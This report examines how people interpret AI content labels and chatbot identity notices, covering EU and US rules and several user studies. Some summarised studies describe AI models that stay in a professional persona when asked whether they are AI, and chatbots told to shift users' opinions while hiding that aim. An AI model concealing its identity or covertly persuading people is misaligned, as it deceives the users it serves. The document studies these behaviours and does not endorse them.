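Someone who notices an AI label still has to interpret it, and researchers and regulators disagree about how much they must get right to count as having understood it. Some are satisfied if people learn that AI had a part in the content. Others also want people to know roughly how much AI did, and to realise that they can't tell from the label whether the content is true.

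A viewer might see "AI" on the flood video, know that AI was involved, and decide that the street never flooded. Under the looser standard, she understood the label and made a separate mistake about the flood, but under the stricter one she misunderstood the label, because it gave her no grounds for that conclusion.

The looser standard is closer to the law. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI made or altered the content, but not how. According to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, an explainer from a civil-society project, deployers can use the EU's basic icon for any AI involvement in a deep fake or in text that needs a label. A two-letter label also has no room for more detail, and a company can't control what its audience already thinks about AI.

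Supporters of the stricter standard argue that people make their own assumptions about whatever a label leaves out. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, told the experts drafting the EU's Code that disclosures should explain the specific role AI played and what people did to make the content trustworthy. Abdallah El Ali, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI who also took part in the drafting, called for labels that show how people and AI shared the work.

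The looser standard does no harm if people who learn only that "AI was involved" don't assume answers to the other questions. If they assume wrong answers, a label can meet that standard and still mislead them.

### What people add to "AI-generated"

The best-known evidence that people fill the gap wrongly is a 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi. Participants trusted headlines labeled "AI-generated" less, whether the headlines were true or false. Labeling a headline "false" lowered their ratings about three times as much, so they didn't treat the two labels as equivalent. They distrusted the "AI-generated" headlines because they assumed that AI had written them entirely, without human supervision. A reader who assumes this about a headline that an editor wrote and a chatbot shortened passes the looser test but fails the stricter one.

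Altay and Gilardi's participants saw the label when it was still unfamiliar, and people may assume something different now. Newspaper readers in 2026 have much more experience with chatbots, so the finding is better evidence that people can misread the label than of how many do so today.

A label's wording also affects what people infer from it. Epstein and colleagues, as summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, asked people which kinds of content various labels would apply to. People correctly linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" to content made with AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A platform that put "manipulated" on a brightened holiday photo would therefore imply that its owner meant to deceive people. "AI-generated" is more neutral, which is one reason researchers often test it.

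Even so, people expect a label to help them decide what is true. Before their experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. They showed participants harmless pictures as well as misleading ones, to avoid suggesting that labels were only for misinformation. Most participants liked the idea of labels, and one said that with them "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Half said they would view a picture more negatively if it had an AI label, though a few said this wouldn't apply to harmless content.

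Eighteen people are too few to show how common these views are, but their answers show that someone can know exactly what "AI-generated" means and still expect more from the label. The participant who no longer had to question herself would probably have answered "Did AI make this picture?" correctly every time.

### Made, modified or retouched

The verb in a label can affect what people think it means, as Meta found in 2024. It was labelling pictures "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard marks in the file, but some editing software left those marks on photographs that people had only retouched. Photographers and other users complained that Meta had falsely flagged their work, and in July it changed the wording to "AI info", which people can tap for details.

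The new label is harder to call wrong, since "AI info" fits a retouched portrait as well as a synthetic one. But viewers who don't tap it learn less than before, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues question how much people can still learn from it about the use of AI. Meta solved its problem with the people who posted the pictures, but the label was meant for viewers, who didn't know how the pictures were made.

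Participants in the focus groups also disagreed about how to label edited pictures. A few thought minor changes such as filters needed no label, because people had used filters without one for years. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, arguing that changing a few pixels can change what a picture means. Some proposed separate labels for generated and edited pictures, but one worried that this would make the system too complicated.

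In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten AI labels or no label. The labels varied in sentiment, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. All ten made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but none significantly changed whether people would like, comment on or share it. How much people trusted the label depended on its design.

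All ten labels met the looser standard. Testing the stricter one would require a different question, because someone who thinks AI made the whole video and someone who thinks AI sharpened it both believe that AI "generated or edited" it. Each group also had only about 80 people, so the experiment is better evidence that labels as a whole have an effect than of how the ten designs rank.

More detailed labels could fix this, but there is little evidence that they do. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes*, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people AI-made images with labels at three levels of detail. People rated the more detailed labels as more transparent and were no less willing to engage with the posts, which offers some reassurance to platforms that fear detailed labels will drive users away. But a transparency rating measures only whether people feel informed,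 and they can feel better informed without being so. The participants who saw a drug warning, for example, overestimated how much of it they had read.

A detailed disclosure can also mislead in ways that a short one can't. *More Human or More AI?*, El Ali's co-written paper on newsroom disclosures, tested four ways of showing readers who did what on a news article: a line of text, two kinds of timeline and a chatbot that answered questions. The line of text was the worst at conveying how people and AI had worked together. But a timeline organised by role exaggerated AI's part in articles that people had mostly written, and one organised by task made articles that AI had mostly written seem more human. Only 32 people took part, so the size of these distortions is uncertain, but designers can't assume that readers will interpret an accurate diagram correctly.

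The European Commission's Code leaves much of this for later. It sets up a voluntary task force to find common ways of disclosing the type of AI involvement and to develop a second layer that people could open from the icon to see what AI changed. It also encourages companies that use their own label to publish an explanation of what it means, including any differences between contexts. An explanation on a company's website will help an inspector more than a viewer, who will see only the label.

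### The EU's test of its icon

The EU's icon comes in a plain version and in versions worded "generated" or "modified". "Generated" means that AI made all of the content, and "modified" means that AI changed part of it. Viewers need to know the difference only when a deployer uses a worded icon. Deployers can add their own text, or a link to more information, to the plain version.

The Code's annex reports that the European Commission tested various designs on people in several member states. The test measured trust, how authentic people thought the content was, and whether they noticed, recognised and understood the icon. All the designs scored highly on noticeability, but those with a clear text label, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants said that explicit text made it clearer what AI had done.

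This result fits the video advertising experiment, in which a text label informed more people than an icon that stayed on screen throughout. It is also unsurprising, since "modified" adds information that "AI" alone doesn't give. The result gives some support to the stricter standard, because participants found "AI" alone less clear about something they apparently wanted to know.

The annex says the Commission will publish the findings and method, but it doesn't seem to have done so by early December 2026. The Commission's question-and-answer page on the Code describes the icons but gives no results. Outsiders therefore don't know how many people took part, which countries they lived in, what the researchers asked or how large the "significant" differences were.

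Some of the missing details bear directly on what the test can prove:

- Whether people saw the icon in a feed or on its own. High noticeability for every design suggests that participants were looking for it, and the advertising experiment's icon did almost nothing for people who weren't.
- What counted as understanding. Someone who answers "AI was used" meets the looser standard, and the annex doesn't mention any question about whether the content was true.
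- Whether "trust" meant trust in the icon or in the content. A rise in the first would be good news, while a rise in the second might not be.
- Whether a comparison group saw the same content without an icon, which researchers need in order to correct for guessing.
- Which languages the test covered. French and Spanish speakers abbreviate artificial intelligence as "IA", so "AI" may be less familiar to them.

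A regulator could reasonably use the test to recommend the icons with words over the plain one, but the test doesn't provide enough evidence to claim that Europeans understand any of them.

### What people conclude from a missing label

Labels can also change how people see posts without one. Researchers first found this in studies of fact-checking. In experiments published in 2020, Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines, and people became slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings, as if those had passed a check. They called this the implied truth effect. The equivalent for AI labels is called the implied authenticity effect.

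In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, and a third saw the label "Misleading" instead. People rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

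| Picture | Change in belief that the event happened, compared with the group that saw no labels |
|---|---|
| AI picture labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI picture labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled pictures | +0.019 |
| Real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI pictures only | +0.011, which could be chance |

People believed labelled pictures less and unlabelled pictures more, and the increase was about a fifth the size of the decrease. With fact-check warnings, it had been about a third.

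The two bottom rows matter most for policy. Most of the increase in belief was in real photographs, where it was correct. The harm would come from people believing unlabelled fakes, but the experiment can't confirm that this happened. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to be sure which kind of picture people became more likely to believe.

How much harm the effect does also depends on how many AI posts a platform labels. Suppose each labelled fake loses 0.091 of belief and each unlabelled fake gains 0.019, the average for all unlabelled pictures. The two effects cancel out when the platform labels a share p of its fakes such that:

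p × 0.091 = (1 − p) × 0.019, which gives p ≈ 0.17

On these figures, labelling fewer than about one in six fakes would increase total belief in them. The five platforms that Indicator tested labelled more than that, about a third. The calculation is rough because it assumes that people draw the same conclusion from a missing label however rare labels are. People who hardly ever see labels have little reason to notice when one is missing, so the effect may be smaller on platforms that label few fakes, where it would otherwise do the most damage.

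"AI-generated" also reduced belief as much as "Misleading" did. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful, without thinking about what it means. That may be right, but both labels came with a sentence about artificial intelligence, and the "Misleading" version added only that the post might mislead. People may have responded to the information both labels shared.

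None of the real photographs in that experiment came with a false story. But many misleading posts use real photographs, such as one of an old flood with a caption saying it happened last night in another town. An AI label can't help with these posts, and the lack of one might make them more convincing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included such posts in their experiment. The table shows how labels in the feed changed the share of participants who rated each kind of claim as true. The researchers reported the first figure, and the others are approximate conversions of the odds ratios in their statistical model.

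| Post | Change in share who believed the claim | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made picture | down about 3 points | Better |
| True claim, AI-made picture | down about 5 points | Worse |
| False claim, human-made picture | up about 3 points | Worse |
| True claim, human-made picture | no detectable change | None |

The third row is the clearest evidence so far that missing labels cause harm, because the people who changed their minds came to believe something false. The figure combines the correctly labelled and mislabelled groups. In the mislabelled group, some human-made pictures wrongly carried an AI label, which should have made people doubt them, so the rise was probably larger in the correctly labelled group.

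Comparing those two groups also suggests that people followed the labels closely, because their answers shifted as one would expect if they had relied on the labels whether or not the labels were correct. A participant in the focus groups had worried that people would "blindly trust that anything that's not tagged" as AI-generated was real.

The fall in belief in the second row can come from understanding the label as well as from misunderstanding it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues take it as a sign that people used the label to judge whether the claim was true, which would be a misunderstanding. But a picture is often the main reason to believe a claim. Someone who believes in the flood because she saw a picture of the water should be less sure when she learns that AI made the picture, even if the flood happened.

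Labeling genuine content too might counter the implied authenticity effect. When Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" labels to true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a similar label for human work, such as "Human-made". AlgoSoc proposed a quality label that would describe how a publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had applied, partly so that people wouldn't take a missing label as proof of human work. Someone would need to check the claims on either kind of label, since a scammer could label an AI-generated doctor "Human-made". Even an accurate "Human-made" label wouldn't show that content is truthful, because a real photograph can have a false caption.

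### A sample answer key

The dispute over standards is about which questions belong on a comprehension test. The answer key below covers one post, a picture of a flooded high street captioned with the town and date. It assumes that the label is accurate and that "AI-generated" means fully AI-made, as it does for the EU's icon. For a broader label such as YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content", the answers are the same as for "AI" alone.

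| Statement | "AI-generated" | "AI-modified" | "AI" alone | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI had a part in making this picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can't tell |
| AI made the whole picture | Yes | No | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| The street flooded on that date | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Whoever posted it meant to mislead people | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

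The looser standard requires only the first row. The stricter standard requires at least the first three. Its supporters dislike the plain icon because, as the second row shows, even a perfect reader can't tell from it how much AI did.

"Can't tell" means that the label alone isn't enough to answer the question. A viewer may know from the local news that the street flooded, and she hasn't misread the label if she says so. Researchers therefore have to ask what she can conclude from the label, and they can ask separately what she believes about the flood.

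Someone who ticked "can't tell" every time would get 11 of the 16 answers right without understanding anything, so a total score would be misleading. Reporting each row separately would show where people go wrong. For example, a viewer who answers "yes" to the first row and "no" to the third for a picture labelled "AI-generated" has noticed the label and taken it to mean "false". A viewer who answers "yes" to the third row for an unlabelled picture may have been misled by the missing label.

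The "No label" column will seem strange to many people, who might reasonably expect a missing label to mean something. It does, but how much depends on what share of AI-made posts the platform labels. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 posts are AI-made and the platform labels a third of them, with no wrong labels. Of the 933 posts without a label, 133 are AI-made, so an unlabelled post has a 14% chance of being AI-made, compared with 20% for a post picked at random. If the platform labelled nine in ten AI-made posts, the chance would fall to about 2%. People could then fairly conclude "Probably not AI", and the answer key would have to change.

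The law also allows a lot of AI content to go unlabelled, because the duty to label doesn't cover private individuals, older deep fakes or text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for. Someone who concludes that an unlabelled article contains no AI writing has therefore misunderstood the rules, even if every publisher has obeyed them.

The key assumes that labels are accurate, and that assumption needs its own question. Some focus group participants were surprised to learn that a human-made picture could get an AI label by mistake. Of the 897 survey participants who compared the two kinds of error, 47% thought they were equally bad, 34% thought missing labels on AI pictures were worse, and 17% thought wrong labels on human-made ones were worse. Most participants also thought that even occasional errors would reduce people's trust in the labels. Someone who fully understands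 AI labels would know that errors happen and would trust a label about as much as the platform's accuracy record justifies, but no platform publishes the record they would need.

### What would settle the dispute

The two standards lead to different predictions about people who know only that AI was involved, so an experiment could compare them. Researchers could show groups of people the same two videos, one with footage of a real flood, brightened by a resident using AI, and one of an invented flood, generated entirely by AI. Each group would see a different label, and everyone would say whether the street in each video had flooded.

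| Label (invented results) | Believe the real flood | Believe the invented flood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| "AI" | 50% | 40% |
| "AI-modified" or "AI-generated", whichever is correct | 60% | 35% |
| A sentence explaining what AI did | 69% | 35% |

Results like these would justify the stricter standard. People shown only the accurate label "AI" would have doubted both videos equally, and only those who knew how much AI had done would still have believed the real flood had happened. If the "AI" row came out close to the bottom row instead, the short label would be enough, and supporters of the looser standard could fairly say that the extra detail was for researchers' benefit.

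Adding a group who read the caption of the invented flood without seeing any video could settle whether people take the label to mean "false". If 40% of this group believed the caption, the 40% in the "AI" row would mean that people had only stopped counting the video as evidence, which is a sensible response. If 55% believed it, the label itself must have counted against the claim, because people shown the label would have been more doubtful than people who saw no video. Either effect could explain the drop in belief in true claims that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found, and adding posts without pictures to their design would show which.

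A proper test of the implied authenticity effect would vary the share of AI posts that carry labels, say from 10% to 90%, and include genuine pictures with false captions. If people became more confident in unlabelled posts only as that share rose, they would be interpreting missing labels sensibly. If they were as confident at 10% as at 90%, they would be treating unreliable labelling as reliable, and a platform that labels few of its AI posts would have a reason to improve its detection before making its labels more prominent.

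No experiment can determine what a label is for. A regulator who only wants people to know that AI was involved could still accept the plain icon despite the results above, and regard viewers' loss of belief in the real flood as their own mistake. The resident who filmed the flood and is no longer believed by her neighbours would probably prefer the sentence.

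## Does one notice tell people they are talking to an AI?

An AI-identity notice has a simpler message than a label on a picture, because "You are talking to an AI" leaves little doubt about how much AI was involved. But a conversation can last for hours, and the person needs to know throughout that they are talking to an AI. Regulators and researchers disagree about how many notices that takes.

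Many regulators think a single notice at the start is usually enough, since people who know they are talking to software have no obvious reason to forget it. Supporters of a permanent badge, such as a line above the message box, say an opening message soon scrolls out of sight. Some American lawmakers want reminders every few hours, mainly in apps where people talk to a simulated friend or partner and may come to treat it as a person.

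### What the laws require

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that talks directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026, without the extra months that providers got for machine-readable marks. The Code of Practice doesn't cover this duty, so the detail is in the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

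The Commission says one prominent notice before the first interaction is "likely to suffice in most instances". It expects reminders in riskier settings, such as chats with children, health or financial advice, AI companions, and conversations with people who may be in distress. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. Providers can't rely on their terms and conditions alone, on a vague word such as "assistant", or on a general statement that a website uses AI. On the phone, a distinctive tone can support a spoken notice but can't replace it.

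The guidelines are unclear about whether one notice covers a person or a session. One paragraph places the notice before the system's first interaction with a particular person, and another places it at the start of each session. Someone who talks to the same bank assistant every Monday would get a single notice under the first paragraph and 52 a year under the second.

Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that the system is an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. A help-desk chatbot doesn't qualify, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

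In the United States, the rules differ by state.

| Law | Who gets a notice | How often | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Anyone talking directly to an AI, unless that is obvious | At the start, with reminders in riskier settings | 2 August 2026 |
| California's bot law | People online whom a bot would otherwise deceive to make a sale or influence a vote | No schedule | July 2019 |
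| New York's companion law | All users of AI companions | At the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California's companion law | Users whom the chatbot could mislead, and all users known to be minors | At least every three hours for minors, no schedule for adults | 1 January 2026 |

LexBlog, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, confirms the dates for the two companion laws. An earlier draft of California's law would have given every user a notice at the start and another every three hours, according to a committee analysis, the California Senate's *SB 243 (Padilla)*. In the enacted version, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, timed reminders go only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, and also suggest taking a break.

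The three-hour rule can be hard to apply because New York's law doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out. Someone might talk to a companion for five hours in a day, spread over ten half-hour sessions. The law requires one notice that day if each session counts as a new interaction, and at least two if they all count as one.

California requires companies to tell adults that a companion chatbot is AI if a "reasonable person" would be misled into thinking it was human. The law firm Skadden, in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies should give the notice anyway. An experiment could help by measuring how many people mistake the chatbot for a human when they get no notice.

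### Why a conversation is harder to test than a post

Everyone who sees a labelled photograph sees the same photograph, but each conversation with a chatbot is different. One customer gets a reply that repeats a question, which reveals that it came from software, and another gets a sympathetic joke. A chatbot might also write differently if it were told that a notice had already identified it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prevented this by never sending the chatbot's server any record of which notice a participant had seen.

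The notice also competes for attention with whatever the person came to do. A customer complaining about a cold pizza is probably looking for the order number when the notice appears.

People's beliefs can also change during a conversation. A customer may accept that she is talking to a chatbot, then get an unusually thoughtful reply and decide that an employee has taken over. In some services she would be right, because staff step in when the software can't handle a request. Researchers therefore need a record of whether a person or the chatbot wrote each message, or they could mark a correct answer as a mistake.

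Eye-tracking can't measure whether callers notice a spoken disclosure. Callers also can't reread it, so anyone who talks over the greeting misses it. Listening carefully to the voice is a poor substitute for the notice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people judged whether the voices in 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls were human or AI-generated, and on average they did worse than chance. Many took pauses, hesitations and emotion as signs of a person, but current speech software can produce all of these. People who miss a spoken notice may therefore feel sure they are talking to a person.

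### How to find out what someone believes

The most direct method is to ask people what they think they were talking to. In *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*, van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024) asked people who had just chatted with a customer-service bot "who or what" they thought was at the other end. People could choose a human being, a computer, artificial intelligence, a chatbot, "I do not know" or "other". The question doesn't reveal the answer, and people who are unsure can say so instead of guessing.

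Like questions about labels, though, this one makes people wary, so a researcher should ask each person only once, at a random point in the conversation. The invented results below show why the timing matters.

| When the researcher asks | Think it's a person, no notice | Think it's a person, one notice at the start | Think it's a person, permanent badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reply | 30% | 8% | 8% |
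| Halfway through | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| At the end | 40% | 24% | 8% |

The single notice would look as good as the badge if people were asked only after the first reply. Asking only at the end would show that 24% were mistaken, but not whether they had missed the notice or stopped believing it.

Another method is to ask people afterwards when they realised. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) describes live video calls with AI agents, after which participants said how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI. The options ran from less than ten seconds to over five minutes, plus "I did not realize". One person who chose that last option had noticed glitches at the start of the call but found them only distracting. A weakness of this method is that the question reveals that they were talking to an AI, and some people may be embarrassed to admit that they were fooled.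 Participants could instead press a button during the call whenever they changed their minds about whether they were talking to an AI. This would avoid relying on memory, but the button would remind them to keep wondering.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, has a similar problem. The researchers first told participants which of their two chat partners was an AI, then asked how strongly they agreed that they had been convinced it was human. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) uses a more careful order. Participants knew from the consent form that their chatbot was an AI, but not that it followed hidden conversational strategies. Interviewers revealed these in stages so they could record what people had thought before learning about the strategies influenced their accounts.

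Researchers can also test whether people remember the notice. Testing a group that had no notice shows how often people falsely remember one. Each person's recall is worth comparing with their belief about what they were talking to. People who remember the notice but answer "a human being" disbelieved or misunderstood it. Those who answer "a chatbot" without remembering the notice either didn't need it or learned from it and then forgot it.

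A company running a live service can count how many people ask the system whether it is human. This needs no questionnaire and works for phone calls, but it measures doubt rather than belief. People who are sure they are talking to a person don't ask, and some who know it's a chatbot ask for fun. A notice that works might raise the count by making people curious, or lower it by answering their question.

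A system's answer when someone asks what it is also acts as a notice. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested whether 16 AI models would admit to being AI when told to play professionals, such as a neurosurgeon, and then questioned about their expertise. Across 19,200 responses, it reports a gap between the models' capacity to disclose and how consistently they did so. If a system sometimes stays in character, some people who ask will end up more mistaken than before.

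### What happened when researchers tried notices

Early research was mostly about whether notices hurt sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a voice bot or a human worker phoned more than 6,200 customers. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7% and calls were much shorter. Customers thought the same bot was less knowledgeable and less caring when it identified itself.

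As in the field test of AI-made advertisements, the drop in sales gives a minimum for how many people noticed the disclosure. At least four in five of the customers who would have bought must have heard it, which is good evidence that people can notice a spoken disclosure. The drop also shows why a seller might want a notice that is easy to miss. Disclosing late in the call reduced the lost sales, but Article 50(5) now prohibits this in the EU because people must be told by the first interaction.

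Van der Goot and colleagues' notice was much easier to miss. In June 2021, 194 people, most of them in the United States, complained about a late, cold pizza to a scripted chatbot named Sara. For about half, Sara's greeting described her as "a chatbot from Yummy to Eat", an invented delivery company. For the others, it left out "a chatbot". Of the people who got the notice, only 24% could pick out the greeting they had seen, and 55% chose the version without "a chatbot".

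Among people given the notice, 14% still thought Sara was human, compared with 26.6% of those who had no notice. Van der Goot and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant and conclude that the notice didn't make people more aware that they were talking to software. Their test compared three answers (human, not human, don't know). Comparing "human" with the other two combined gives a gap of about 13 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 24. Because this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, it is weak evidence that the notice worked, but the data don't strongly support the claim that it did nothing either.

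Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice was very hard to miss. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to win their support for a policy. One group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that they were talking to an AI, and then saw a banner above and below the messages throughout the conversation. Afterwards, 97.8% of this group remembered the label.

| Measure | One word in the greeting (2021) | Card and permanent banner (2026) |
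|---|---|---|
| Remembered the notice | 24% | 97.8% |
| "Remembered" it without having had one | 5.3% | 29.5% |
| Remembered it, corrected for false memories | 20% | 97% |
| Knew it was software, with the notice | 81% | 98–99% |
| Knew it was software, without the notice | 67% | 98–99% |

People remembered the card and banner much better than the single word. But the card and banner added almost nothing to what people knew, because nearly everyone without them also knew that they were talking to an AI. The single word may have informed more people, even though most couldn't remember it. False memories also suggest that remembering a notice is a poor measure of whether it informed people. In 2026, nearly three in ten people who had no notice remembered one, probably because they knew it was an AI and assumed they had been told.

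The two studies can't show whether a banner works better than an opening line, because they used different chatbots and participants in different years. People had much more experience of chatbots by 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had also passed attention checks, and may not have expected to chat with a person in an online survey. A customer who rings her bank has more reason to expect a person.

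A provider could cite a result like the 98–99% without a notice to argue that its system is obviously an AI. The 67% for Sara would be far too low to support that argument. The provider would still have to test its own users, because the Commission doesn't allow the exception for obvious AI where children or other vulnerable people might not realise they are talking to one.

A badge can also appear beside every message. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), 2,611 people joined small group chats, some of which included a bot with a name such as "Alex (AI Moderator)". The bot widened the range of arguments even when its name identified it as an AI. This suggests that a badge need not make a bot useless, but the chats were about whether to use AI in healthcare, so participants were already thinking about AI.

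The evidence on voice has changed less since 2019. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an automated interviewer that told people in its introduction that it was an AI and let them end the call. They had no warning beforehand. A researcher could extend this design by randomly varying when the notice came and comparing how many people hung up in the following seconds. The extra hang-ups after the notice would give a minimum for how many people heard it, because some who stayed on the line might have heard it too.

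### Knowing it is software and treating it like a person

People who know they are talking to software may still respond as if it were a person. Before their experiment, van der Goot and colleagues interviewed eight people who used both versions of Sara. Seven were fairly sure even the version without a notice wasn't human, because it answered so fast, asked for the same information twice and made no typing mistakes. They still called the chatbot "she" and described it as friendly, and one said, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine."

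The experiments found the same. People rated Sara as equally warm and humanlike with and without the notice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 among people who had the notice and 12.6 points among those who didn't, and the two groups felt about equally warm towards the chatbot. Disclosing the chatbot's aim did make a difference. A third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide that it was doing so, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

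In companion apps, people may have a stronger reason to respond this way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people who chatted with the companion app Replika for three weeks. Those who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships with others. Participants chose nothing about the app and knew it was a chatbot, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference.

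Whether this counts against the notice depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to tell people they are talking to an AI, the notice has worked for a user who calls Replika "she" and knows it is software. But the Commission's guidelines also list avoiding overreliance as a purpose of Article 50(1), and a notice that leaves people just as easily persuaded does little to achieve that. A test should therefore report knowledge and behaviour separately. Otherwise, a company could claim to have reduced overreliance by showing only that people knew they were talking to an AI.

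### Can reminders do harm?

The laws with timed reminders are based on the assumption that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human make people less attached to it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in a 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to companions they knew weren't human.

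Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could backfire. People often confide in a chatbot because they know that it won't judge or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. For a lonely person, being told again that their only source of support isn't real may be painful. They warn that in the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The paper's case against the assumption behind the laws is stronger than its case that reminders cause harm. The attachment studies show that knowing a chatbot isn't human isn't enough to prevent attachment. But the harms are predictions, and the paper doesn't report an experiment comparing users who got reminders with users who didn't. The two arguments are also in tension, because a reminder gives users no new reason to confide in a chatbot if they already know it isn't human. It could still hurt them by bringing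 that fact to mind at a bad moment, so the danger depends on timing.

Defenders of reminders can reply that leaving people undisturbed has risks too. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people feeling lonelier even if they enjoy the conversation. Because the experiment concerned the effects of chatting, it supports California's suggestion to take a break better than repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Defenders can also say that children may be less sure than adults of what they are talking to, which is a reason to limit timed reminders to minors, as California did.

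*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, suggests that chatbots could occasionally break character to remind people that they are talking to an AI. It also suggests regularly inviting users to change the chatbot's personality settings, as players do in role-playing games, to show that someone designed the character. This might be gentler than a banner, but the review warns that people may still respond as they would to a person.

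Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when to send reminders and when to pause them, rather than abolish them, and also which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). They disagree with the Commission's guidelines about conversations in which users may be in emotional distress. The Commission lists these among the settings likely to need reminders, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt people there.

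### How to settle how often a notice is needed

Two experiments would answer most of this question. One would test whether people continue to know that they are talking to an AI, and the other how reminders affect people who already know.

To test whether people know they are talking to an AI, researchers would randomly give them no notice, one notice at the start, a permanent badge, or a notice at the start with reminders. They would ask each person once, at a random point, who or what they were talking to. The chats and calls should be long enough for beliefs to change, and some should include a handover to a real employee. A company can lawfully give some users extra notices but usually can't withhold a required one, so the group without a notice would have to be people who had agreed to join a study and were told the truth afterwards.

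If mistakes stayed as rare at the end of a conversation as after the first reply, one notice would be enough. If they became more common, the notice could be repeated when they began to rise. That might be after 20 minutes in a text chat or after a transfer on a phone call, and neither has any particular connection with three hours.

The number of participants needed depends on how many people are mistaken to begin with. If 20% of people with one notice thought they were talking to a person, and a badge cut that to 10%, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 2% and 1%, as they might be among people like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, each group would need about 2,300 people, and even a perfect badge could correct only one person in 50.

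To test whether reminders cause harm, researchers would follow existing users of companion apps for several weeks. The Replika study cites evidence that relationships with chatbots take about a week of regular use to form, so a single session would miss the relationships at issue. One group would get reminders that the companion isn't human, another would get only suggestions to take a break, and a third would get nothing after the opening notice. California's law combines the two messages, so an experiment that copied it couldn't separate their effects. The researchers would measure loneliness, distress and time in the app, decide in advance how to analyse the loneliest users separately, and have clinicians ready to step in.

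The laws may already allow a rougher test. New York requires timed reminders for adults and California doesn't, so researchers with access to an app's records could compare how adults' use changed in each state after November 2025. The comparison would fail if the company gave everyone reminders. Otherwise, if New Yorkers' use barely changed, that would be evidence against the idea that reminders loosen attachment. If their use fell, researchers would still have to ask the people who left whether they felt better or had only lost someone to talk to.

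## What a sound test would look like and what should count as a pass

An experiment can show that a permanent badge corrects more mistakes than an opening line, but a regulator must also decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Drug regulators and the organisations that standardise safety signs have faced this question for decades, and several have set a numerical limit.

### Pass marks already in use

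The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a drug company to test whether ordinary people understand the label on a nonprescription medicine. Under the FDA's guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the company first chooses the messages that would do the most harm if misunderstood and sets a target comprehension rate for each. People then read the label and apply it to invented cases, such as whether a pregnant woman can take the drug. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is above the target.

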